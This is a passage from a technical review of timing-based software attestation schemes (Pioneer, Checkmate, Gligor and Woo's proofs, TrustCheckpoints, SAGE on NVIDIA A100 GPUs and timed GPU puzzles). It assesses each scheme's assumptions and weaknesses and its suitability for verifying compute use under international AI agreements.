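The forgery slowed the whole computation by only 1.7 percent, or about 1.9 ms, but the verifier could still distinguish it from an honest answer. On a typical machine, the expected range of times for honest answers was about half a millisecond wide. A few honest answers fell well outside that range, but the fastest were only 0.6 to 0.8 ms quicker than average, so a forgery that beat its own average by as much would still have been late.

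The researchers also tested whether a verifier could time one machine and apply the result to all the others. They took about 200 readings from each machine, set limits three standard deviations on either side of the average, and tried every machine's limits on every other machine. At most two honest readings in a row fell outside the limits, so a verifier that raised the alarm only after three in a row would have had no false alarms in these data. Distance had little effect. When the team moved two desktops between one and ten links away, the extra delay became noticeable only once the traffic passed through three routers.

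These are good results for the method, and they came from people who had not designed it. But they cover the detection of only one forgery, and Kovah and colleagues said they couldn't guarantee that either their checksum or their attack was the fastest possible. They doubted that security companies could master the details of every processor and thought chip makers should help produce one reference version for each design.

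Pioneer is designed for a single processor, but these desktops had four cores. Making the other cores wait during the test introduced up to 16 ms of unpredictable delay, more than eight times the delay from the forgery, so the researchers left them free. They also timed machines that passed their challenge to an outside helper. A helper of the same speed added about 1.5 ms, but a slow laptop that used a faster desktop answered 17 ms sooner than it could alone.

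A verifier can remove network delay from the measurement by using a clock inside the PC. Many office computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can sign a reading of its own clock. Others had proposed timing the checksum this way, and Kovah and colleagues implemented the idea. They found that TPMs of the same model gave different readings for the same computation, so the verifier would need a separate baseline for each machine. The chip also added at least a second to a test that otherwise took a tenth of a second.

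### Before and after the test

The forgery in these trials tried to finish within the time limit. A prover can avoid this time pressure by having nothing to hide while the test runs, which exploits the check-to-use gap. Kovah and colleagues considered this the most effective kind of attack on timing-based schemes, ahead of outside helpers, and saw the same pattern in most of the earlier generic attacks. Wurster's attack, for example, needs to show the clean copy only while the test is reading it.

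They identified three conditions for such an attack. The prover's hidden software must be able to detect when a test is about to start, stay somewhere unchecked during the test, and return soon afterwards. If the verifier can remove any one of these conditions, the attack no longer succeeds every time.

Some systems check memory from outside the main processor, or from a more privileged layer of software, and can start without warning. Surprise is harder for a checksum that runs alongside the software it checks, because altered software can detect when the test is called. Kovah and colleagues knew of no existing technique that would fully prevent this detection. They thought the verifier might in future send a small, new piece of code each time, which the prover would not have time to analyse.

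Removing the hiding place would require checking all of memory. This may be possible on a small sensor, but on a PC hidden code could go unrecognised among the temporary data.

The researchers therefore concentrated on making it hard for malicious software to return after a test, and closed several of the obvious routes. They then built an attack that used a route they had left open. It removed itself before each test and used an ordinary Windows scheduling feature to regain control almost as soon as the test ended, and Checkmate never detected it. Adding that feature to the list of checks would have started what they called a losing game, since Windows offers many other ways to do the same thing. They suggested running overlapping tests on several cores in a random order, so that a test still in progress might catch software that returned when another ended.

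Even hidden software that always escapes detection has to stop working during each test, so a program that records keystrokes, for instance, may miss some. More frequent tests interrupt the hidden software more often, but they can also slow the machine. Testing the desktops every two minutes had no measurable effect on their speed. Testing every two seconds, the shortest interval Checkmate allowed, slowed a processor benchmark by 4.8 percent, close to the 5.6 percent of the time that the tests took up.

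A device that controls equipment may not be able to pause for even a tenth of a second. RealSWATT, from 2021, addresses this problem. Surminski, whose dissertation covers the scheme, calls it the first software-based remote attestation for embedded systems with real-time constraints, meaning devices that must finish each task by a fixed time. Adding security software to such a device often changes the timing of its normal tasks, so RealSWATT is meant to leave most of the work to the remote verifier. This makes it easier to test devices while they are in use, and to test them more often, though a prover can still change its behaviour between tests.

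Kovah and colleagues compared the field to the early days of cryptography, when designers relied on rules of thumb. They did not think this ruled out practical use, since engineers had adopted AES, a major encryption standard, because it resisted known attacks, even though no one had proved it secure. The comparison is less reassuring for a timed checksum, where a modest improvement in speed can break the scheme. In 2025 *TrustCheckpoints* still described SWATT and Pioneer as largely heuristic, because neither has a proven limit on how much work a prover can hide.

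| Scheme | Assumption that failed or came into dispute | Margin | Reply or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuinity (reconstruction) | A cheating prover must imitate the whole processor | Attack 35% slower, allowance 35%; 42% slower with another compiler setting | Kennell and Jamieson: wrong processor, no cache data, time to analyse the test not counted |
| SWATT and ICE-based schemes | The designers knew the fastest cheat | Attack on SWATT faster than the one its designers had considered | Perrig and van Doorn published a refutation; the attackers stood by their results |
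| Pioneer and similar checksums | One address always leads to one copy of the code | No added time per pass | Self-modifying code (Giffin and colleagues); a checksum that fills the second-level cache (Jakobsson) |
| Schemes that fill free memory | A full memory has no room for other code | Average space saved 12% to 47% of the program | A strict deadline; storing the program compressed (Vetter and Westhoff) |
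| Schemes that check only program memory | Unaltered code behaves as intended | No altered instructions to detect | Perrig and van Doorn: the schemes mainly establish code integrity; Kovah and colleagues added return addresses to the checksum |
| Checkmate | A passed test also vouches for what runs afterwards | Forgery detected at 1.7% slower; software that left before the test not detected | Overlapping tests on several cores, proposed but not built |

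## What time and memory limits can prove in theory

The previous schemes set their deadlines by the best cheat anyone had thought of. From 2013, researchers tried to remove that dependence by stating conditions for the machine and the checksum. If both meet them, a cheating prover's chance of success stays below a known limit, whatever method it uses.

### Listing the ways to cheat

*A Security Framework for the Analysis and Design of Software Attestation*, by Armknecht, Sadeghi and colleagues (2013), was an early attempt to derive an upper limit on a cheating prover's success. *Practical Analysis Framework for Software-based Attestation Scheme*, by Li, Hu and colleagues, traces that limit to six possible weaknesses. The memory may contain predictable data, which a prover can guess instead of storing. The order in which the test reads memory may not be random enough, or there may be a quicker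 way to compute the addresses. The prover may be able to predict the checksum before finishing it, or reach it by a different calculation. It may also have prepared answers in advance.

Four of these concern the quality of the random-number generator and the checksum function, and are hard to measure. Li and colleagues set them aside, arguing that designers can always switch to better functions. That argument is weaker for a timed checksum than for ordinary cryptography, because the checksum code must also be time-optimal, which Li and colleagues simply assume.

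They give formulas for the other two weaknesses. In their general scheme, the verifier first overwrites the device's data memory with random values, so it knows everything the test will read. The test then follows SWATT's pattern of random reads and a running checksum.

Suppose a prover has replaced part of the memory. Let *q* be its best chance of supplying the right contents for one read within the time allowed, *n* the number of reads and *ℓ* the length of the checksum in bits. Its chance of passing is

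*q*ⁿ + (1 − *q*ⁿ) × 2^(−*ℓ*)

The first term is the chance of getting every read right, and the second is the chance of getting at least one wrong but still producing the correct checksum by luck. If the prover has replaced a thousandth of the memory and cannot recover any of it in time, *q* is 0.999. The first term is about 37 percent after 1,000 reads and 0.005 percent after 10,000. After 44,340 reads, it is no larger than the chance of guessing a 64-bit checksum.

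If the prover's memory can hold prepared answers to a share *b* of the possible challenges, its chance of passing is *b* + (1 − *b*) × 2^(−*ℓ*), where the second term again covers a lucky guess. A hypothetical device with 8 million bits of memory and 64-bit answers could store the answer to every 16-bit challenge, but to only about 0.002 percent of 32-bit challenges.

To use the formula, a designer still has to find *q*, which depends on the best possible way of hiding data and recovering it quickly. Li and colleagues concede that finding the best way is very hard and that the difficulty limits the use of their framework.

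### How long a test can be

Adding network delay to the model exposes a conflict. Let *h* be the honest computing time and *D* the deadline, as before. Let *T*min and *T*max be the shortest and longest round trips between verifier and prover, and *A* the shortest round trip between the prover and an outside helper. Accepting every honest answer requires *D* ≥ *h* + *T*max. Excluding even a helper that computes instantly requires *D* < *A* + *T*min. Both are possible only if

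*h* + (*T*max − *T*min) < *A*

The honest computation time plus the variation in network delay must be less than the round-trip time to the helper. But detecting altered code despite that variation requires a long computation.

SCUBA, a scheme for repairing the software on wireless sensors, uses a computation that takes 2.864 seconds on a network with round trips of about 22 to 51 milliseconds. The best cheat its designers knew was 3 percent slower, and the verifier can detect the added delay of about 86 milliseconds. Li and colleagues confirmed that this delay is detectable, but found that no deadline could rule out help from another device on the same network. SCUBA's designers had assumed that the attacker was absent during the test, which Li and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for a wireless network.

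VIPER checks the built-in software of components such as network cards from inside the same PC. Its computation takes 827 nanoseconds, which is short enough to exclude a helper but allows only three steps. Those steps use at most 3 of the 26 registers meant to hold the checksum. VIPER repeats the computation 300 times, but each time a prover may be able to use some of the remaining registers. VIPER also has no separate random-number generator to choose its addresses, so the test may never reach some parts of memory.

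The fourth weakness they reported is that SWATT makes 320,000 reads for a single checksum, about seven times the 44,340 calculated above. They recommend 11 shorter checksums instead, which would make a lucky guess much less likely. But their own timing condition favours longer computations when network delay varies, so the advice suits a device on a steady connection. They found all four weaknesses by comparing the published designs with their own conditions, and did not build attacks.

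### A root of trust without secrets

Gligor and Woo set out to prove what the others had assumed, that nobody can make the checksum code faster or smaller. They wanted to establish a root of trust, meaning that a machine contains exactly what the verifier chose and starts running the verifier's code in that state. They call their method unconditional because it doesn't need secrets or a trusted chip and assumes no limit on the attacker's computing power. It does need true random numbers and a correct specification of the machine.

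Their checksum treats the contents of memory as the coefficients of a polynomial. For example, memory holding the numbers 4, 7 and 2 becomes 4*x*² + 7*x* + 2. Horner's rule rewrites this as (4*x* + 7)*x* + 2, which takes two multiplications instead of three. To keep the numbers small, the machine divides by a prime number *p* after each step and keeps only the remainder.

The challenge consists of *x* and *k* other random numbers. The machine uses the *k* numbers to compute a mask for each word of memory (a word is the fixed-size unit in which a processor handles data), then XORs the word with its mask to get the coefficient. In this invented example, *p* is 11, *x* is 3 and the *k* numbers are 3 and 5. The mask for position *i* is the remainder when 3 + 5(*i* + 1) is divided by 11.

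| Position | Memory word | Mask | Coefficient | Running result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 × 3 + 7 = 19, remainder 8 |
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 8 × 3 + 2 = 26, remainder 4 |

The answer is 4. If the middle word were 6 instead of 5, its coefficient would be 4 and the answer would be 6. In a real test, the polynomial has a coefficient for every word of memory, including the words that hold the test program. On a 32-bit machine, *p* is about 2.1 billion.

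The verifier could instead send a separate random coefficient for every word. These would arrive in several packets, and a prover could start work on the early ones, which can cut the number of multiplications by about half. A few random numbers arrive together, so the prover can't get this head start. Gligor and Woo also choose *k* so that the numbers fill all the general-purpose registers, as Pioneer's checksum does.

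The proof has to establish the minimum memory as well as the minimum time. If some program could return the right answer with ten fewer words of memory, a prover could use those ten words to store data of its own. Mathematicians had already shown that Horner's rule is the best method when the only operations are addition and multiplication and the numbers come from an infinite set. A computer meets neither condition, because it handles a finite set of numbers and has many other instructions.

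Gligor and Woo proved a version for an abstract computer with a large, realistic set of instructions, each taking one unit of time. Each step of Horner's rule takes four instructions (multiply, take the remainder, add, take the remainder), plus two to run the loop. A polynomial with *d* + 1 coefficients therefore needs 6*d* instructions and *d* + 11 words of memory. Without the masks, the three-coefficient example above needs 12 instructions and 13 words. These are the minimum time and memory, and no other program can achieve both at once. For the masked version, they give a minimum of *k* + 22 words and (6*k* − 4) × 6*d* units of time.

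These minimums apply to honest programs, so the proof also has to cover a prover that rewrites the code after seeing the challenge. Such a prover can guess the answer, run a different calculation, or start the honest one and predict its result. Gligor and Woo proved that, however powerful the prover is, it has at most a 3/*p* chance of beating either limit. On a 32-bit machine, that is about one in 700 million.

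The set-up code turns interrupts off before the calculation begins, for the same reason as in Pioneer. The verifier arranges this code so that skipping any instruction changes the memory the polynomial covers.

A computer also contains several devices that could help one another, such as processor cores and disk controllers. If the verifier tests them one after another, an untested device can corrupt one that has already passed. Gligor and Woo test them all at once and lengthen the faster devices' tasks so that all finish at almost the same time.

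In a preliminary trial on a small ARM computer with 512 megabytes of memory, the calculation took nearly 700 seconds, about 6 percent less than the fastest published time for Pioneer's checksum on the same hardware.

### TrustCheckpoints on a real board

Friedrich Doku and Peter Dinda built a working version, *TrustCheckpoints*, on a RockPro64, an inexpensive single-board computer. The test covered 192 kilobytes of fast on-chip memory and used one processor core, with the others switched off. A separate microcontroller timed the answers over a serial cable. The device went through the memory 500 times in a random order, which took about 9.6 seconds.

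The researchers ran the honest test 50 times, and its duration had a standard deviation of 185 microseconds. They then imitated the smallest cheat they could think of, hiding a single instruction, by moving one word out of the tested memory on every pass. This added about 4,000 microseconds in total when the word went to main memory, and about 1,000 when it went to a faster area reserved for communicating with other components.

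All three statistical rules for raising the alarm caught every dishonest run. Two gave no false alarms, and the third wrongly flagged 9 percent of honest runs in one of the comparisons. These rates are imprecise, since zero errors in 50 runs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6 percent.

The smaller delay is only 0.01 percent of the running time, compared with about 1 percent for Pioneer. A clock running 0.01 percent fast would cancel it. Overheating alone can slow the board by tens of milliseconds, many times the delay the verifier must detect. The designers therefore require a fixed clock speed, cooling and inactive peripherals, and recommend remeasuring the honest running time whenever the board's power supply, cooling or built-in software changes.

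One pass over all 4 gigabytes of main memory took about 28 minutes. For routine use, the paper suggests testing the on-chip memory first, then using the verified code there to check the rest of memory with an ordinary hash.

### How far the proofs reach

The minimums hold for the abstract computer, but real computers differ from it in ways that affect timing. The ARM chip in Gligor and Woo's trial had no instruction for integer division, so the compiler used a longer routine instead. Turning off the chip's caches made the calculation 53 times slower, whereas in the abstract model every instruction takes the same time. *TrustCheckpoints* restates the minimum number of instructions as a minimum number of clock cycles, but its processor can start two instructions in one cycle. In practice, its deadline comes from timing a trusted board. The proof gives a reason to expect cheating to take longer,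 but the extra time has to be measured on real hardware.

Gligor, in *What's Necessary to Establish Malware Freedom Unconditionally?*, acknowledges that such gaps may exist. On a real machine, for example, one program may compute a function in less time but with more memory than another. A verifier needs a function with a single best program, because otherwise a prover could choose the program that saves whichever resource it wants to use elsewhere.

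The proofs also require an isolated device. Gligor's conclusion holds only if the machine cannot secretly get the answer from a powerful remote system in time, and he assumes the attacker cannot change the hardware. Gligor and Woo would attach the verifier directly to the computer's main internal connection. That may suit an owner checking a machine for an intruder's software, but an AI operator may object to a rival's device inside its servers. Their method also applies only when a machine starts up, so it cannot show what the machine runs later.

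Much less is known about complex parallel processors. In a 2019 conference talk, Gligor and Woo said that complexity theory offers "very few" exact lower bounds, and none for the specifications of real devices. Their own proof excludes GPUs because, they argue, malicious software on a GPU does not survive switching it off. That is reasonable when the threat is a hidden intruder, but in an AI agreement the concern is a program that the operator deliberately loads after switching the chip on.

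Their abstract computer also has no floating-point instructions, which handle numbers with fractional parts and perform most AI computation. Gligor and Woo omit them because they are slower than whole-number instructions on ordinary processors when each step must wait for the previous one. This leaves open what a prover could do with a GPU, which has many arithmetic units running in parallel. Horner's rule evaluates a polynomial one step at a time, but a polynomial is a sum, so several units can compute different parts of it at once. For ordinary multi-core machines, Gligor and Woo give every core its own test, but they expect at most about 16 cores and controllers in total, far fewer than the arithmetic units in a GPU.

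Doku and Dinda argue that more advanced processors could not defeat *TrustCheckpoints*, because each step depends on the previous result. The arithmetic in their published algorithm does have this dependence, but the order of addresses depends only on the verifier's random seed, so a processor can work out later addresses early and begin fetching their contents. They tested only a simple core that runs instructions in order. For future work, they propose functions whose running time depends on how fast memory can deliver data, however many processors share the work.

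## A timed checksum on a data-centre GPU

To test a GPU, a timed checksum has to keep thousands of arithmetic units busy at once. As far as its designers knew, SAGE (Software-based Attestation for GPU Execution) was the first timed checksum for a GPU. They built it for NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020. One of them, Adrian Perrig, had also helped design SWATT and Pioneer.

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) is designed for a customer who sends sensitive work, such as medical or financial data, to a GPU in a server that an attacker may have taken over. The customer needs to know that the GPU is running the customer's program unaltered. The verifier runs on the same server, inside an SGX enclave, a protected area built into some Intel processors. The customer first checks the enclave remotely, and the enclave then tests the GPU over the server's internal connection,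 where the delay is only about 500 nanoseconds. This removes the network from the measurement, but the customer has to trust Intel's chip.

### Keeping every unit busy

The A100 has 108 multiprocessors that can each run 2,048 threads at once, so the whole chip can run 221,184. A thread is one sequence of instructions with its own registers.

The enclave copies the test code into GPU memory and sends a separate challenge to each multiprocessor, which uses it to set the starting values of its threads. Each thread then repeatedly uses its running checksum to choose an address in the memory under test, reads the 32-bit number stored there, and adds it to the checksum. As in SWATT, a prover that has altered part of the code must therefore check every read.

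A read from main memory takes 250 to 500 clock cycles, which would give a prover plenty of time for other work. SAGE fills the wait with arithmetic of the form

*X* ← *X* + (*X* shifted by *N* binary digits)

The shifts alternate between left and right because the chip handles the two kinds in separate pipelines, and each pipeline can accept a new instruction only every second cycle.

The GPU also hides delays by switching between threads. It runs them in groups of 32, called warps. A multiprocessor holds 64 warps and issues instructions for 4 of them in each cycle. If a warp works for *X* cycles and then waits for *Y*, the others can fill the gap as long as

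*Y* ≤ *X* × (64/4 − 1) = 15*X*

A read that waits 250 cycles therefore needs at least 17 cycles of useful work to go with it. The test also uses all 65,536 registers in each multiprocessor, 32 per thread. A prover that needs more has to keep the extra values in shared memory, which takes about 30 cycles to access, compared with 4 for a register.

At the end, the GPU adds up the threads' checksums, first within each warp, then within larger blocks and finally across the chip, to produce a single 32-bit answer. Gligor and Woo's proof left open what a prover could do by using many arithmetic units on one polynomial. SAGE avoids that problem by giving each thread its own checksum, but it has no comparable proof.

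Writing code this optimised was difficult because NVIDIA publishes little about the instructions its chips run. The researchers worked out the instruction format from existing NVIDIA libraries and their own samples, then wrote a program to generate the instructions directly. Their version ran about 230 percent faster than the same checksum produced by NVIDIA's optimising assembler. If the deadline had been based on the assembler's version, a prover running the faster code would have had more than half the time left for other work.

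### From a checksum to a running program

Once the GPU has passed, the enclave needs a private channel to it, but the two share no secret. SAGE uses the checksum as a temporary secret, since for a moment only the GPU under test should have it. The method adapts SAKE, a protocol for wireless sensors. In the steps below, *g* and *p* are public numbers, and *H* is a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

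1. The enclave picks a secret number *a* and computes *v*₀ = *g*ᵃ mod *p* (the remainder after division by *p*), *v*₁ = *H*(*v*₀) and *v*₂ = *H*(*v*₁). It sends *v*₂ and starts its clock.
2. The GPU uses *v*₂ as the challenge and computes the checksum *c*. It picks a random number *r*, computes *w*₀ = *H*(*c*, *r*), *w*₁ = *H*(*w*₀) and *w*₂ = *H*(*w*₁), and returns *w*₂ with an authentication code that only someone who knows *c* could have made.
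3. The enclave stops its clock and abandons the exchange if the reply is late.
4. The GPU picks a secret number *b* and computes *k* = *g*ᵇ mod *p*. The enclave reveals *v*₁, and the GPU replies with *w*₁, *k* and an authentication code for *k* based on *w*₀.
5. The enclave reveals *v*₀ and the GPU reveals *r*. Each side checks that the hashes match what it received earlier.
6. Both sides compute the same key, the enclave as *k*ᵃ mod *p* and the GPU as *v*₀ᵇ mod *p*.

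An attacker who works out the checksum after the deadline is too late, because the GPU has already committed to *w*₂. The researchers confirmed with Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols, that the key stays secret. Their proof assumes the checksum is a short-lived secret, so the proof is only as reliable as the timing test.

In the 2023 conference version, the GPU then accepts only commands authenticated with this key (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023). The enclave sends the customer's program and data, encrypted if necessary, and the code that has just passed the test launches the program itself. As in Pioneer, this closes the gap between the check and the start of the program. The guarantee lasts until the program ends, and the GPU has to pass another test before it runs the next program.

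If the customer's program uses only part of the GPU, an attacker could use the rest. In 2022 the designers planned for the test code to occupy the spare capacity, but the conference version requires customers to write programs that fill the GPU. For programs that run longer than about 14 milliseconds, SAGE adds less than 5 percent to the running time, not counting encryption. It does not yet support software such as TensorFlow, which divides its work between the CPU and the GPU.

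### Half a second on an A100

Ivanov and colleagues measured four versions of the checksum. To defend against copied code, the last two rewrite some of their own instructions as they run.

| | Basic version | One instruction added | Self-modifying | Self-modifying, with an inner loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in main loop | 428 | 429 | 8,342 | 8,342 |
| Passes through main loop | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
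| Average time on the GPU | 0.4941 s | 0.4977 s | 0.1309 s | 12.40 s |
| Share of the GPU's peak speed | 99% | 98% | 75% | 100% |
| Time to check the answer, AMD processor | 21.6 s | 21.6 s | 9.99 s | 497 s |
| Time to check the answer, Intel processor | 102 s | 102 s | 47.0 s | 2,337 s |

Over 100 runs, the basic version's running time had a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. The researchers set the deadline 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds. When they added a single instruction that does nothing, the fastest time they reported was 0.4966 seconds. They concluded that nobody could insert even one instruction without a detectable delay.

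The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The deadline is only 0.2 ms, or 0.04 percent of the running time, below the fastest altered time. One extra instruction in 428 should lengthen the run by about 0.23 percent, to 0.4953 seconds, which would meet the deadline. The measured slowdown was three times as large, perhaps because the extra instruction disrupted the scheduling of the others. The researchers report only this one alteration. They give no standard deviation for the altered runs and describe 0.4966 seconds both as a minimum and as an average over 100 runs, so it's unclear how often an altered version would pass. An A100 with a clock 0.7 percent faster than declared would hide the entire average delay.

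The researchers estimate that an honest GPU misses the deadline about once in 200 tests, and the enclave then starts again. This is a minor nuisance for a customer with one GPU, but a hypothetical agreement that tested 10,000 GPUs every hour would produce about 50 false alarms an hour. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verifying AI agreements, warns that a technical mismatch doesn't reveal its own cause, and that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation. The deadline can't easily be moved later, because three standard deviations above the average is 0.4968 seconds, which is already later than the fastest altered time. Ivanov and colleagues suggest running more passes, which helps as long as the random variation grows more slowly than the running time.

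Checking the answer is slow because an ordinary processor has to repeat the work of 221,184 threads. The AMD machine took 44 times as long as the GPU. The Intel processor, the only one of the two that can host the enclave, took 206 times as long. The enclave chooses the challenge, so it could calculate the answer beforehand, as Genuinity's verifier did, but it would still need the same processor time. At 102 seconds per test, testing a server's eight GPUs every hour would take nearly 14 minutes of processor time per hour.

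### How much memory the test covers

The designers also estimated the chance that the test never reads a particular location, using the same reasoning as for SWATT. With 524,288 locations and *k* random reads, the chance is (1 − 1/524,288)ᵏ. The 2022 version describes a calculation for 100,000 reads, but its printed formula uses 1,000,000. It gives the result as 0.082 and calls it negligible. The formula gives about 0.83 for 100,000 reads and 0.15 for 1,000,000.

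The conference version correctly calculates 0.0085 for 2,500,000 reads. The designers again call this negligible, but it means about 4,450 of the 524,288 locations would go unread, and the timed run in the table had only 100,000 passes.

The design is probably better than either calculation suggests. Both count a single sequence of reads, but Ivanov and colleagues show in their conference slides that every thread chooses its own addresses. If each thread makes one read per pass, the timed run makes about 22 billion reads, or about 42,000 per location, and the chance of missing any location is practically zero.

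A more serious limit for an AI agreement is that the checksum covers only a small region of memory. The designers give its size as 524,288 bytes in one place and as that many 32-bit integers, or about 2 megabytes, in another. The A100 they tested has 40 gigabytes of memory, so either way the checksum covers less than 0.01 percent of it and does not check the rest, where a model's weights would be.

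### The defence that was left out

Pioneer includes the address of the current instruction in its checksum to catch altered code that computes the checksum over a clean copy. Ivanov and colleagues explain that this would be useless on a GPU, because a prover could substitute the expected address as a constant without losing any time.

The checksum uses self-modifying code, a technique Giffin and colleagues had used on ordinary processors. On each pass, the checksum overwrites the shift amount *N* in one of its own instructions. A prover with two copies of the code would have to keep changing both, which takes time.

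The GPU runs its instructions from a cache, which doesn't update when the version in memory changes. The A100 has no command to clear this cache, so the code has to be too big to fit in it, which forces the old instructions out. The designers therefore enlarged the loop from 428 instructions to 8,342, slightly more than the 128-kilobyte cache can hold. The GPU then spent much of its time waiting for instructions, and its speed fell from 99 to 75 percent of peak.

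The main result is undermined because the researchers measured the effect of an added instruction only on the version without self-modifying code, which has no defence against a clean copy. The version with the defence leaves a quarter of the GPU's capacity unused, and they report neither its timing variation nor a test with an added instruction. One instruction is only about 0.012 percent of that version's longer loop, while the standard deviation in the basic version was 0.18 percent of the running time. The designers acknowledge that the large loop limits the delay an inserted instruction can cause.

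The unused quarter matters for AI in particular because other code could use it to run the A100's tensor cores, the units designed for multiplying tables of numbers. The checksum does not use these cores itself. It blocks them only by taking every opportunity to issue an instruction, and at 75 percent it leaves some of those opportunities free.

An inner loop brought the speed back to 100 percent, but checking the answer then took more than 8 minutes on the AMD processor and 39 on the Intel one, which the designers considered impractical. They think NVIDIA could solve the problem by adding an instruction that clears the cache, with little or no change to the chip's design.

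The two versions also differ on whether the checksum is time-optimal. In 2022 the designers argued that nobody could speed up the code because it already ran at the GPU's peak speed. But peak speed means only that the chip issues instructions as fast as it can, and a different program might reach the same answer with fewer instructions. In the conference version, the designers drop this argument. They mention the risk of mathematical shortcuts through long runs of shifts, which they tried to prevent by interrupting the runs with memory reads. They say a guarantee would require something like Gligor and Woo's method, and leave adapting it to GPUs for future work.

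### When the operator owns the GPU

SAGE's customer wants one particular program to run correctly and doesn't care what the GPU does afterwards. An inspector under an AI agreement instead wants to know that the operator never runs anything forbidden, on this GPU or any other.

The inspector can also trust fewer parties. In 2022 SAGE's designers allowed for an attacker who had physical access to the server but could not tamper with the GPU chip. The conference version covers only a remote attacker who can change software. It assumes the verifier knows the exact GPU model, number of cores, memory layout and clock speed, which it describes as practical when the user or a trusted cloud provider manages the hardware. In an agreement between states, the operator under suspicion manages the hardware.

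Ivanov and colleagues present software attestation's independence from secrets embedded in hardware as an advantage, because attackers have extracted such secrets before. The test on the GPU needs no such secret, but the verifier that sets the test, keeps the time and holds the key runs in an SGX enclave, which depends on a secret in an Intel chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have repeatedly broken SGX with practical attacks, and it focuses on the case where neither the server nor the GPU is trustworthy. Ivanov and colleagues exclude attacks on SGX. They also don't explain how the enclave gets a clock that a hostile operating system can't alter, although the timing test depends on one.

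SAGE also relies on NVIDIA's driver and the software that passes work to the GPU, both of which run outside the enclave. The designers suggested moving them inside but left this for later, and their conference slides still list both as trusted. They assume that the attacker cannot exploit undocumented GPU features, and consider the manufacturer responsible for ensuring this. A state with its own chip engineers might find such features.

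Even the intended customer would struggle to rule out outside helpers. Within one server, the designers would test the GPUs in order, starting with the most powerful. To exclude helpers in other servers, they propose shortening the test until the margin in the deadline is smaller than the network delay. In the published run that margin is 2.3 ms, while Pioneer's designers measured delays below 0.25 ms on their local network. A helper faster than an A100 is harder to exclude, because the time it saves can offset the delay. With a delay of 0.25 ms, Li and colleagues' condition for excluding even an instant helper would limit the test to about 50 passes instead of 100,000. Nobody has reported whether one added instruction would still be detectable in the timing of such a short test.

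In SAGE, the verifier acts for the customer who supplied the program, so it can know every byte. In an agreement, the program belongs to the prover, who may want to keep it secret from the verifier. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, notes that evidence of what ran on the prover's hardware contains business secrets and customer data, and proposes that the verifier receive only signed hashes at first. A SAGE verifier that had only a program's hash could confirm that the GPU launched the matching program, but could not tell what the program does.

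### What later researchers added

No published study appears to have repeated SAGE's timing measurements or tried to break its checksum, so the figures above come only from its designers. The 2024 survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* lists SAGE as a complement to hardware protection, much as the designers do.

In *WarpGuard*, Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), at NVIDIA and two British universities, study what happens after a program launches. They describe SAGE as the closest earlier work on GPUs, but point out that it checks a program only before it starts. Guo and colleagues showed in 2024 that return-oriented attacks also work on GPUs, where faulty input can trigger one inside an unaltered program. The main processor also decides which program the GPU runs and with how many threads, so an attacker who controls that processor can swap one approved program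 for another.

WarpGuard records the path that a program takes through its code and compares it with the permitted paths. It detected a reproduction of Guo and colleagues' attack on a small NVIDIA board. But the recording slowed eight AI programs by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9, or 15 to 120 in its more detailed form. WarpGuard also depends on the operating system, the driver and the recording software being trustworthy, so it would be even less useful than SAGE against an operator who controls them.

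Other work examines the assumption that the verifier knows which GPU it is testing. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measured how long each multiprocessor takes to reach different regions of memory. The pattern differed between GPU generations. On NVIDIA's B200, which consists of two connected chips, reaching the far chip took 30 extra clock cycles. On another GPU, the pattern stayed almost constant through six hours of heavy use, with a median variation of 0.09 cycles. The method also told two individual GPUs apart, but they were different models, and the paper relies on earlier studies to claim that it would work on two GPUs of the same model.

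A test like this could make it harder to pass off a newer GPU as an A100, though Alpay and Alpay did not test an A100 or combine their method with a checksum. Their method identifies the chip but not the code. They describe it as a check on cooperative hosts and say it is not tamper-proof against a host with physical control.

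## Timed puzzles that estimate how busy a GPU is

SAGE tests whether a GPU is running one particular program. Monfared and colleagues tried the simpler task of measuring how much of the GPU other work is using, whatever that work is. The verifier sends puzzles that take a known time on a free GPU, and a late answer suggests that something else is using the chip. The verifier doesn't need an enclave or a copy of the operator's software.

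The researchers built four such probes, each loading a different part of the chip, and tested them on two NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, the small T4 and the much larger H100. They describe the results as heuristic indicators of use and do not claim to prove that a GPU carried out any particular computation.

### Hash puzzles

In a proof of work, the verifier sets a target and the prover has to find an input whose hash falls below it. The only practical method is to try one input after another, so a valid answer shows that somebody has probably made a great many attempts. The verifier can check the answer by computing a single hash. Cryptocurrencies rely on such puzzles, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using them to confirm that chips declared to be mining cryptocurrency really are.

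If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the GPU makes *R* attempts per second, the average time to a solution is 1/(*R* × *p*) seconds. A competing program that halves the rate of attempts doubles the average time. The verifier puts a fresh challenge in every puzzle.

Monfared and colleagues chose the hash function Argon2id, which they set to use 1 megabyte of memory for each attempt. Many threads search at once, which loads both the GPU's memory and its general-purpose arithmetic units, known as CUDA cores. Other kinds of processor cannot easily keep up because their memory is slower.

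How long a puzzle takes depends heavily on luck. On a T4, 1,000 puzzles took an average of 18.8 seconds each, but half took less than 13.2 seconds. In theory, about one in seven takes more than twice the average, so a single late answer is weak evidence that the GPU is busy.

### Chains of sequential steps

A verifiable delay function is a calculation whose steps must run one after another, so extra processors can't speed it up, and whose result is quick to check. The version in these tests repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *N*, the product of two large primes.

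Suppose *N* is 77 and the starting number is 4. Three squarings give 16, then 25 (the remainder when 256 is divided by 77), then 9 (the remainder when 625 is divided by 77). Anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip most of a long chain of squarings, so the prover must not know the factors.

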